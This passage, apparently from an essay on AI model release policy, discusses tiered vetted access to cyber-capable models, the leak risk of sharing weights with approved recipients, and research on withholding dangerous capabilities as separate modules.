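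OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes an example of vetted access with two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models with safeguards adapted to security work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for authorised hacking research. The programme would help a company like Hugging Face only if the company had obtained approval before an attack. Mishcon de Reya warns that restricting access may favour large companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

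A developer could instead let approved users download the weights, an option that Tse and colleagues also recommend considering. This preserves offline use and full fine-tuning, but each recipient adds a risk that the model will leak. If each of 50 recipients had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, there would be about a 39% chance of at least one leak. The safeguards would then deserve little more credit than those of an open release, particularly if the model would still be dangerous several years later.

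Researchers are also looking for ways to publish a model without its most dangerous abilities. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have worked on training methods that confine selected capabilities to separate modules, which a developer could withhold from the published weights. Tse and colleagues note that such methods have succeeded only at small scale. They may suit hazardous biology better than autonomy, as data filtering does, for the same reasons.
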